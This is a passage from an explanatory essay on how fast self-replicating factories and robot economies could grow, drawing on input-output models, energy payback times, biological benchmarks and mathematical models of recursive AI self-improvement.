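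Modular robots come closer to von Neumann's original picture, since they build from finished parts. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest example. Each module has two motorized joints, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. A robot made of five modules crawled up to five loose ones and picked them up with its magnets. The new modules folded into the parent's shape, and the two robots pulled apart. A three-module robot did the same. A person steered every step of the collecting, each type of robot succeeded once, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether an offspring can reproduce. The robots in *Robot Metabolism* (2024) can also grow and repair themselves by taking in loose links or parts of other robots, as long as they have a supply of "robot material". In terms of closure, both projects are at the assembly stage, and the modules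 come from ordinary industry.

Factories where robots help make robots are older than recent headlines suggest. Freitas and Zachary report that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant in 1980 where robots would make other robots, with about 100 people supervising. Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) nevertheless calls a plant of the Chinese company XPENG the first.

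The new plants are larger. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened one in Liuzhou that can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, or one every ten minutes while the line is running. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTECH's own robots unstack, load and transport goods there, alongside human staff. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) also says that robots "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage in the current phase. In California, 1X plans to raise its output from 10,000 home robots a year to 100,000 by the end of 2027 (Assembly Magazine, 2026).

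These plants show that robots can do some of the work of making robots. They show little about closure, because they start with components made by other companies. The Next Web's *The factory that built your iPhone is now building the robot* describes humanoid robots as a new product of the supply chain that already makes smartphones.

### Intelligence and supply chains

Many people who expect self-replicating machines soon think that intelligence was the missing ingredient. Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) starts from the old observation that a machine shop can make any of its own parts, given steel, time and a machinist. If AI can now do the machinist's job, the shop can copy itself. Feynman's "Autofac" is a metal box one meter across, full of small machine tools and robot arms, with most of its software running in a distant data center.

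Feynman estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build a machine shop. Tools at one-fifth of the normal size work five times as fast. A robot that never rests would get the work done another four times as fast, but its clumsiness would halve that gain. Each copy would therefore take a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Going by the proportions of the American economy, an Autofac's materials would be 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else. Once the Autofacs have built windmills and a steel mill, people would have to supply only a one-kilogram "starter pack" for each copy.

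Some engineering studies support this view. Borgue and Hein name immature AI as one of the main limits on their design, but they wrote in 2020, and AI has improved a lot since. Metzger and colleagues expect that sufficiently skilled robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth.

One reader of Feynman's post replied that weight is the wrong measure. Steel is cheap because it is easy to work, and most of the effort goes into the kilogram of parts that the Autofac can't make. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs, whose starter packs would contain a million tons of chips, motor wire, abrasives and other supplies. An enormous industry would have to grow elsewhere to provide them. The same reader thought that an Autofac under human remote control had been technically possible for decades, but not competitive.

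Cases where people already supply the intelligence are a fair test of Feynman's claim. A RepRap owner, the operator who steers the robots of Zhang and colleagues, and a machinist alone in a well-equipped shop all lack the means to make a motor controller from sand. For a seed the size of a shed, or even of the NASA factory, the supply chain is a tighter limit than intelligence.

However, a supply chain also depends on the intelligence of the people who design and run its machines. Shubov estimates that designing just the system that shapes and assembles parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years, and capable AI could do much of that work. It could also take over from Metzger's remote operators. But AI can't make a chip foundry from a good design alone. Something has to dig the ore, purify the reagents and build the machines that build the foundry, which takes time and equipment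 even when nobody makes a mistake.

The seed may therefore have to be much larger than the single factory in the thought experiment, perhaps as large as a whole country's industry. An economy of that size can already make nearly all its own parts, but it needs millions of people to run it, so intelligence could be the main thing missing from a seed on that scale. AI-controlled factories could also start smaller inside the human economy and buy their chips, as long as someone was willing to sell them.

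## How fast the copies could multiply

If the seed has to be as large as a country's industry, there is good information about what each part of it needs from the others. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of analyses, Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving uses government statistics to calculate how fast such an economy could copy itself if robots and computers did all the work. He otherwise keeps technology as it is, so the new factories are no better than the old ones. He calculates a doubling time of about a year, the same copying time that the NASA team chose as a trial value for its lunar factory.

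### The Von Neumann growth rate

The method goes back to von Neumann, who also studied economic growth. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an economy or factory system can grow if it reinvests all its output.

Suppose an economy has only steel mills and machine shops, and both use the same kind of machine. Each machine in a mill makes 10 tons of steel a year. Each machine in a shop makes 2 new machines a year, and every new machine takes 5 tons of steel. One machine in ten wears out each year. If the economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest with 50 in the mills and 50 in the shops. The mills then make 500 tons of steel a year, exactly enough for the 100 new machines the shops can build. Ten machines wear out, so the economy gains 90 machines, a growth rate of 0.9 a year.

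New machines start work as soon as they leave the shop, so growth compounds within the year, and 100 machines become about 246 rather than the 190 there would be without compounding. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, or about nine months here.

The growth rate depends heavily on the mix of machines. With 10 machines in the mills and 90 in the shops, there is only enough steel for 20 new machines, and the growth rate starts at 0.1. Trouble in one sector also slows the other. If poorer ore cuts a mill machine's output to 5 tons a year, the best mix has two thirds of the machines in the mills, and the growth rate drops to about 0.57.

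Binder does the same calculation for 398 sectors of the American economy, using the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of table in the 1930s. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, recounts that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Other tables give the equipment and buildings in each industry and how quickly they wear out. If x is the list of what all the sectors produce in a year, the fastest growth satisfies

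x = Ax + Dx + λKx

Here Ax is what the sectors use up in production, such as the electricity used to make aluminum. Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and Kx is the total stock of equipment and buildings, which grows at the rate λ. Nothing is left for people to consume. Only one mix of sectors lets them all grow together at the maximum rate, and λ for that mix is the Von Neumann growth rate.

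To replace the workers, Binder adds a sector that makes robots and one that sells computing. A robot's body costs $30,000 in the central estimate. A robot that works around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Computing is cheaper still if 10^15 operations a second, the central estimate, are enough to match a human brain. One server with eight chips would then replace more than a hundred workers. However, plausible estimates of the operations needed span four orders of magnitude.

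The growth rate also depends on how many hours the factories run. With today's hours, it is 0.56 a year. If every plant runs day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with realistic stops for maintenance, it rises to 0.79, and the economy doubles every ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the round-the-clock rate falls to 0.46, which means doubling every year and a half. At 0.79, an economy would grow a thousandfold in under nine years, so it would reach limits of space and energy long before three centuries had passed.

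Robots make up only 1.4 percent of this economy's output, and data centers 0.5 percent. Machinery rises from 1.1 percent of output today to 17.1 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Most of the copying effort therefore goes into buildings, machine tools and metal, and even a large error in the price of a robot does not change the overall result much.

### Ore, oil, delays and consumption

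A growing economy uses up its best ores first and then needs more equipment for every ton of metal. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. This lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

Copper could become a more serious problem later. Mined ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. In an economy ten times as large, the figure would fall to roughly 0.15 percent. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper is scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminum, which is far more plentiful, could replace copper in most wiring.

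Oil would run short much sooner. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. There is enough coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore also calculates how fast an all-electric economy would grow, using forecast costs for 2030. The growth rate is 0.50 a year with nuclear plants and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, so the economy doubles in roughly a year and a half. The solar figure is probably too high because it assumes only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this is not nearly enough for a reliable supply.

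Construction delays slow growth because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model of this. If capital produces new capital at a rate a, and each new piece has to wait for a time τ before it starts work, the growth rate satisfies

λ = a × e^(−λτ)

If the productivity of capital, a, is 1 per year and the delay is one year, the growth rate is 0.57 per year. Making the capital ten times as productive with the same delay raises the growth rate to 1.75 per year, only about three times as high. So once the doubling time is about as short as the delay, further gains in productivity help less and less, and the best way to speed up growth is to shorten the time it takes to build the machines.

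At a growth rate of 0.79, construction delays are tolerable. If building materials sit unused for an average of one year, the rate falls to 0.60, and at two years it falls to 0.49. This average is about half the construction time, because materials keep arriving until just before the factory opens. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

People would also want to consume part of the output. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half of it would double every 20 months, and the flow of goods to people would double just as often. The table adds these effects one at a time and assumes the factories run day and night. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save.

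| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

All the rows apply to the seed except the last, because in the thought experiment the engineers have left and nobody consumes anything.

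### Starting from the wrong mix

All these rates are for an economy with the best mix of sectors, which no real economy has. The United States is like the toy economy with too few machines in the mills. It has plenty of shops, offices and hospitals, but little capacity to make machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore also models the transition to the best mix, with living standards held at today's level. In this model, machinery and metal production double within months. Energy grows the slowest of the important sectors, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. If the economy saves half its output and construction delays average half a year, energy production takes 4.3 years to double for the first time and another 2.3 years to double again.

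A seed designed for the purpose could start with the right mix and use better methods than today's without inventing anything. Binder estimates that this would raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Part of the gain comes from leaving out everything needed only for human workers, such as offices and drivers' cabs, and part comes from using cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since durability is worth little when the economy will be many times larger before a machine breaks down.

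Some of the best methods for fast growth are old. The Von Neumann growth rate of the American economy, calculated with free labor, has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades engineers saved labor by using more machinery, so the economy had to build more equipment for each unit of output. A 1947 steel mill needs many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per ton of steel, which makes it the better choice if the workers are cheap robots. Binder admits that the estimated decline combines many effects, each uncertain. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make goods similar enough to compare with those of earlier decades.

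None of this gets the doubling time down to the five weeks that Carl Feynman calculated for the Autofac, which is fast largely because its tools are small. In a comment on Binder's series, Feynman adds that a miniature economy could build full-sized goods later. But costs shrink at different rates as a factory gets smaller, and some do not shrink at all. Nobody in the discussion worked out how this affects the doubling time.

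### Energy payback time

As the machines multiply, their power supply must grow too. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all that energy went into making more panels, the stock could grow by at most a tenth per day. The growth rate therefore cannot exceed 1 divided by the payback time, and these panels need at least 6.9 days to double.

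Present-day solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. For an all-electric economy that uses ordinary solar farms, Binder estimates that the whole electricity sector would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital. The same measure is about a month for machine tools and less than three weeks for iron and steel. Electricity is therefore the obvious place to start if the aim is to copy everything as fast as possible.

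Most of an ordinary solar panel's mass is there to keep it working outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough, because by the time it fails it will be a small part of the stock. Binder's design is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over fields, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light, each half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. One square meter has a mass of about 100 grams, takes 4.1 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night. At that rate, it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

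The film is of little use to a factory that is far away or runs at night. Binder adds cables, voltage converters, a 1,000-kilometer power line, and batteries that turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. With these additions, the payback time is 10.4 days. Nearly two thirds of the energy goes into the cables, converters and power line. If the factories stood beside the panels and worked only in daylight, the payback time would be 1.7 days.

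This still leaves out the energy for building the smelters and other plants that make the parts. In an ordinary economy that adds little, since a smelter runs for decades. In an economy that grows at a rate λ, however, the average age of a smelter is only 1/λ, so it has had little time to produce anything. Binder's aluminum smelting cell must run for about 16 days before the metal it has made contains as much energy, in this accounting sense, as the cell itself. Adding up 36 processes of this kind gives

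10.4λ + 154λ² = 1

where λ is the growth rate per day. The first term is for the solar grid and the second is for the factories. The solution is about 0.054 a day, which means a doubling in 13 days. When Binder includes the time it takes to process the materials and build the factories, this becomes 16 days. Designs with and without batteries and long power lines give 9 to 23 days. Even if every step in the supply chain adds twelve days of transport and waiting, the limit stays between about ten days and a month.

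So far this system exists only on paper. Manufacturers do not yet make such perovskite panels at scale, and researchers have run the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not for a year. Binder worked out the design and the sizes of the plants with help from the AI model Claude, and warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. But the energy goes into many different materials, so an error in the figure for one would not change the total much. Using the equipment factories have today instead of the design's lighter plants would lengthen the doubling time, but only to 32 days.

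The two-week limit applies only to the energy sector, and other parts of the economy may be slower. Binder calculates that with present technology, completely free energy would raise the economy's maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder expects that improved mining and smelting could keep up with the new power system, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips. Their supply chains are much longer, and how fast they could grow is hard to work out from basic physics.

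### What algae can and cannot do

Some living things copy themselves much faster than any of these systems. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* describes a cyanobacterium that lives on light and carbon dioxide and can double in 1.9 hours. That is a growth rate of about 3,200 a year, compared with 0.79 for Binder's economy. The marine alga *Picochlorum celeri* takes about two hours to double.

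These are laboratory records, and the cyanobacterium needed 41°C, continuous bright light, extra carbon dioxide and a prepared growth medium. Outdoors, growth soon depends on how much sunlight falls on each square meter. According to *Cas9 deletion of lutein biosynthesis in the marine alga Picochlorum celeri*, the alga produced an average of 31 grams per square meter per day over four months, the best result of any marine strain in a US government testing program. At that rate, a pond holding 100 grams per square meter needs about three days to add another 100, however quickly a single cell can divide. Binder's solar film, which also has a mass of about 100 grams per square meter, collects the energy for its own replacement in 28 hours.

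Algae also can't generate electricity, form large and stable structures, or send energy over long distances, so Binder concludes that nothing like them could power an industrial economy. Algae show that copying in hours is physically possible for something that makes only more of itself, but the seed has to make furnaces and computers.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use living things as a benchmark for how fast robots might eventually multiply. They expect growth to speed up in three stages.

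At first, people still do the physical work, but AI systems direct it. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double each worker's output, and that better-run firms could then triple output. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI and take up manual work might double it once more. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold, but this is a one-time gain, because people can work only so fast and their number does not double every year.

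In the next stage, robots take over the work, including making more robots, and output can compound. Using two calculations, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. The first calculation starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the value of its physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which they shorten because AI could manage the factories better and run them at night. The second starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so its work could cover the price of a copy in five months. They lengthen this because doubling that fast would require new factories to be built within weeks.

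These estimates add little support to Binder's figure, because Binder helped suggest the first method to Davidson and Hadshar, and they give the second one less weight. The adjustments are mostly guesses. In an appendix, they put the likely real-world doubling time at "a few years". They expect better designs to double the growth rate itself after the number of robots has doubled one to five times.

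The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things are generally quicker to build, as bacteria show. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the maximum speed using animals with brains, because a useful replicator must be able to do complicated tasks. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests "days or weeks" as the limit. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings.

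It isn't clear how good a guide animals are to how fast machines could replicate. One reader objected that evolution has no reason to find the fastest possible replicator, so a fly's speed is achievable but may not be the limit. But flies and rats also eat food that other organisms have made, so their closure is low, and a factory that starts from rock has far more to do. Binder adds that nanotechnology would still need to store energy overnight and send it across a continent. The energy supply could perhaps double in several days, but only if the tiny machines did everything on the spot.

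### Chips, customers and likelihood

Readers of Binder's series questioned whether chip production could double every year, because the industry is extremely complex, its equipment takes a long time to order and install, and more money may not make it grow much faster. One of them thought a chip shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long delays by building more chip factories early. Binder admitted that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of the tables and that the series had not examined it in detail.

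The objection is strong because the method is weakest here. The tables show what an average dollar of machinery takes to make, and Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, so the method in effect assumes that American industry could make a lithography machine from the same inputs as other machines of its broad type. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip may be much easier to produce in large numbers, and they might be good enough for many robots. But a seed that buys its chips cannot grow faster than the chip industry for long.

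Economists have a more general version of this worry. Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output, so rapid progress on most tasks adds little if a few improve slowly. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. That works for tasks that need people, but it does not help if the weak link is a machine or material that nobody can produce quickly.

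Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could absorb at least three doublings. After that, growth would need some other purpose. One person replied that arms races and projects to remake the world could provide one, and neither has a natural limit. Another compared the situation to a player building automated factories on an alien planet, where it hardly matters whether the native creatures want the products. The seed needs no customers either, because its output goes into more factories.

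Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible, "but say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, since a maximum growth rate describes what machines could do if someone built them and let them run. Binder argues separately that someone would, because a country that allowed the robots would be far richer within a few years, so a ban would have to hold everywhere and indefinitely. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the input-output tables provide no evidence for it. They also do not show whether AI and robots will ever do every job that the calculation gives them. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but points out that they are then predicting that full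 automation will not happen.

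## How improvement compounds from one generation to the next

Binder's yearly doubling assumes that technology stays the same. If the seed also improves its design, each improvement may help it find the next one sooner. But it makes the easy improvements early, and the rest may take so much more work that even a better designer finds them more slowly.

### An equation for self-improvement

Let A be some measure of the machine's capability, such as the speed of its computers. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that most recent models of self-improving AI use:

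dA/dt = k × A^r

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k sets the pace at the start, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. If r is 0, the machine improves at the same pace however capable it becomes. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the pace, and if r is 2, doubling A quadruples it. The table shows what happens to a machine that starts at A = 1 and initially improves by 10 percent a year.

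| r | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 256 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | about 11 trillion |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite after 100 years |
| 2 | infinite after 10 years | – | – |

When r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the percentage rate rises over time, so growth is super-exponential. In this equation, such growth is also singular, meaning that A passes every finite level before a fixed date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) was surprised that an exponent of 2 produces an infinity, and then found that any exponent above 1 does. An exponent closer to 1 only postpones the date. With an exponent of 1.01, the machine in the table would take 1,000 years to reach infinity.

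The human population grew super-exponentially for much of its history. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that the population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, 660 years to double again, and then 140, 60 and 40 years for the next three doublings. More people could farm more land, and they also thought of better ways to farm it. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population, which corresponds to r = 2. The population did not become infinite, and its growth has slowed since the 1960s. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite machine either. The equation is useful if it fits a substantial part of the curve before other factors dominate.

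Growth can also be super-exponential without being singular. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log A, then A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from each other. In continuous equations like this one, though, such cases occupy only a very narrow range between exponential and singular growth.

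### Where the exponent comes from

To estimate r for research, modelers have borrowed an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology lowers the percentage growth rate by about 30 percent, unless more researchers join. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is therefore slower than exponential.

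The result changes if the researchers are programs and A is the efficiency with which computers run them. A stock of computers C can then run L = C × A researchers, so every gain in efficiency also adds researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the original growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.1, as in the fourth row of the table.

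This model describes gains in efficiency, not intelligence. After ten doublings of A, the same computers run 1,024 times as many researchers, but none is more intelligent than the first. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and points out that nobody using this approach has yet modeled an intelligence explosion. The model may understate what could happen, because a machine could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was a better use of its effort. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, thought that would often be the case, because the parts of one large mind can share everything they know, while separate scientists have to put their knowledge into words.

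### Infinity in four years

Solomonoff also produced one of the first mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. Ord's simplified version is a case of Chalmers's "speed explosion", with AI researchers who run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

If S is the total time in years, the first doubling takes 2 years and the rest take S/2, because they form the same series at half the length. So S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and at the end the computers are infinitely fast.

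The original model, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes the cost of the machines. At that time, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every four years. Solomonoff assumed this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. The model begins when ten thousand human-level machines, enough to match the whole profession, would cost $100 million. If people then spend $10 million a year on such machines, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens this to less than five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to more than 21.

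Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are no longer valid. Computing costs had kept falling only because engineers found new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and the expectation that they would keep finding them was only faith based on past performance. But Solomonoff did think scientific capacity would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

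Weakening the assumptions does not easily remove the infinity. In Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), every new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and faster computers produce knowledge faster. Moravec thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect. The infinity remained when he assumed that computing power grew only with the square of knowledge, but disappeared when he made computing power proportional to knowledge, which left ordinary exponential growth.

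### Ord's correction

In all these equations, an improvement starts helping with the next one immediately, but real improvements come in steps because a new version can't do any work until it is finished. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter for sound, but a round of AI improvement can take months or years.

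Let A_n be the machine's capability after n rounds. The stepwise version of the equation with r = 2 and k = 1 is A_(n+1) = A_n + A_n². Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is super-exponential, but every value is finite because a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity.

To reach infinity by a fixed date, the machine has to complete infinitely many rounds before then. That is possible only if the generation time, the length of a round, shrinks towards zero fast enough. Write T_n for the generation time of round n and ΔA_n for the gain in capability during that round. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

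T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite.

Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. He calls the requirement on capability the boundlessness condition. A singularity requires both. If the rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if A is multiplied by 2^A in every round. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, all the rounds together take about 101 years. A then passes every finite level within that time, even if its gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

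Singular growth, which reaches infinity by a fixed date, therefore depends mainly on rounds getting shorter, and larger gains per round cannot produce it by themselves. The human population, for example, could never have grown this way, because people take decades to grow up no matter how many of them there are.

Solomonoff's series, in Ord's version, meets both conditions because each round takes half as long as the one before. But suppose no round can take less than a month, perhaps because the machine needs that long to build and test a new computer. The first five doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, the computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. After five years they are about 262,000 times as fast. If the shortest possible round is six months, they are only 16 times as fast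 after four years and about 65,000 times as fast after ten.

A minimum generation time removes the infinity, but growth can still be very fast. Doubling every month for a century would multiply the starting value by a 362-digit number, though physical limits would stop the process long before that. Over three centuries, the difference between singular and exponential growth therefore has little effect on where the machine ends up. It has more effect on how much warning people get, which depends heavily on the minimum generation time.

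Doubling time, unlike generation time, depends on how much each round achieves as well as how long it takes. A round that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. In the sequence from 1 to 3.3 million, the doubling time shrinks towards zero even if every round takes a year. A shrinking doubling time is therefore a sign of super-exponential growth, but it does not mean that A will reach infinity in a finite time.

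### Software, chip design and chip factories

The minimum length of a round depends on what the machine is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. The last column of the table gives the paper's rough estimate, for each loop, of the chance that progress would keep accelerating by itself once AI did all the work. These estimates leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

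| Feedback loop | What the AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, training methods and data | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and build up a stock of chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Uses robots to build and run more chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% |

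Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first, because the work is all done on computers and AI companies already have the data they need to automate it. Chip design depends more on knowledge that engineers pass on in person and on physical experiments. Chip production needs advanced robots as well.

The slowest loop is also the most likely to accelerate. Robots that build robots multiply exponentially while materials last, and if their design also keeps improving, growth is faster than exponential. The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their review of research on growth under advanced AI. They conclude that self-replicating machines would raise economic growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

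Some software loops are much faster than three months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the ordinary program that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds. Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. By contrast, a successor to today's most advanced lithography machines might take decades to design. Each of these times could shrink, but probably not to zero.

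The seed controls all three loops. It could change its software many times while building its next chip factory, and whenever it ran out of good ideas for software, new chips would give it more computing power to work with. Its overall pace would then depend on the slow loops. This is a serious problem for predictions of an explosion within months, but it matters much less over three centuries.

### Strong or diminishing returns

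In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, made a well-known case that a mind would get strong returns from reinvesting its work in larger, faster or better-designed minds. The best evidence is human evolution. Natural selection turned an ape's brain into a human one within a few million years, with no obvious sign that each further gain needed much more selection than the last. Natural selection did not get better at finding improvements during that time, so a machine that used its gains to improve its search should do better. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, note that Yudkowsky also drew on chess programs and economic growth, and expected an explosion to last "months or years, or days or seconds".

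The argument from evolution is a good reason to doubt that intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level. It is weaker evidence about how fast machines could improve, because it does not show how hard the steps beyond human intelligence are or how quickly a machine could test a new design.

The best evidence for diminishing returns comes from the history of technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. Early attempts at self-improving programs were also disappointing. Solomonoff recounts that the General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs, never improved its own methods. Eurisko, a later program, discovered useful rules of thumb in several fields but could not find good ones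 for improving itself.

Even if ideas get harder to find, progress could still speed up, because a self-improving machine also gains researchers. Whether it does depends on how many times the technology doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If this number, the research return, is more than 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Semiconductors are among the industries where ideas have become harder to find, yet historical data suggest that each doubling of research on computer hardware produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar.

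Most estimates for software are close to 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill list research returns of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning with limited resources), 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1 for current AI because training efficiency and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year.

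Davidson and Houlden start from the figure of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

1. Better training makes a model more capable as well as cheaper, so they double the figure to 2.8.
2. Improvements made after the main training raise it to 4.
3. In their scenario the supply of computers stays fixed, so the growing number of researchers cannot run more experiments. This lowers the figure to 3.
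4. Past researchers could also find easy improvements each time larger computers became available. Without larger computers, the figure falls to 1.7.
5. Returns will probably get worse as software improves, which brings the figure down to 1.2 by about 2030.

Their plausible range is 0.4 to 3.6. The middle value depends heavily on judgement, since omitting the first adjustment would lower it to well below 1, and omitting the fourth would raise it to about 2.

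Davidson and Houlden also use the letter r, but for the research return, not the exponent in the growth equation. With their middle values for crowding and for the importance of experiments, a research return of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of only about 1.05, so each doubling would take about 3 percent less time than the one before. The return falls as software approaches its limits, dropping below 1 about a sixth of the way there. In the middle case, most of the extra speed therefore comes from the first jump, when AI replaces the human researchers. They assume that 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher, and guess that software would then improve 8 times as fast.

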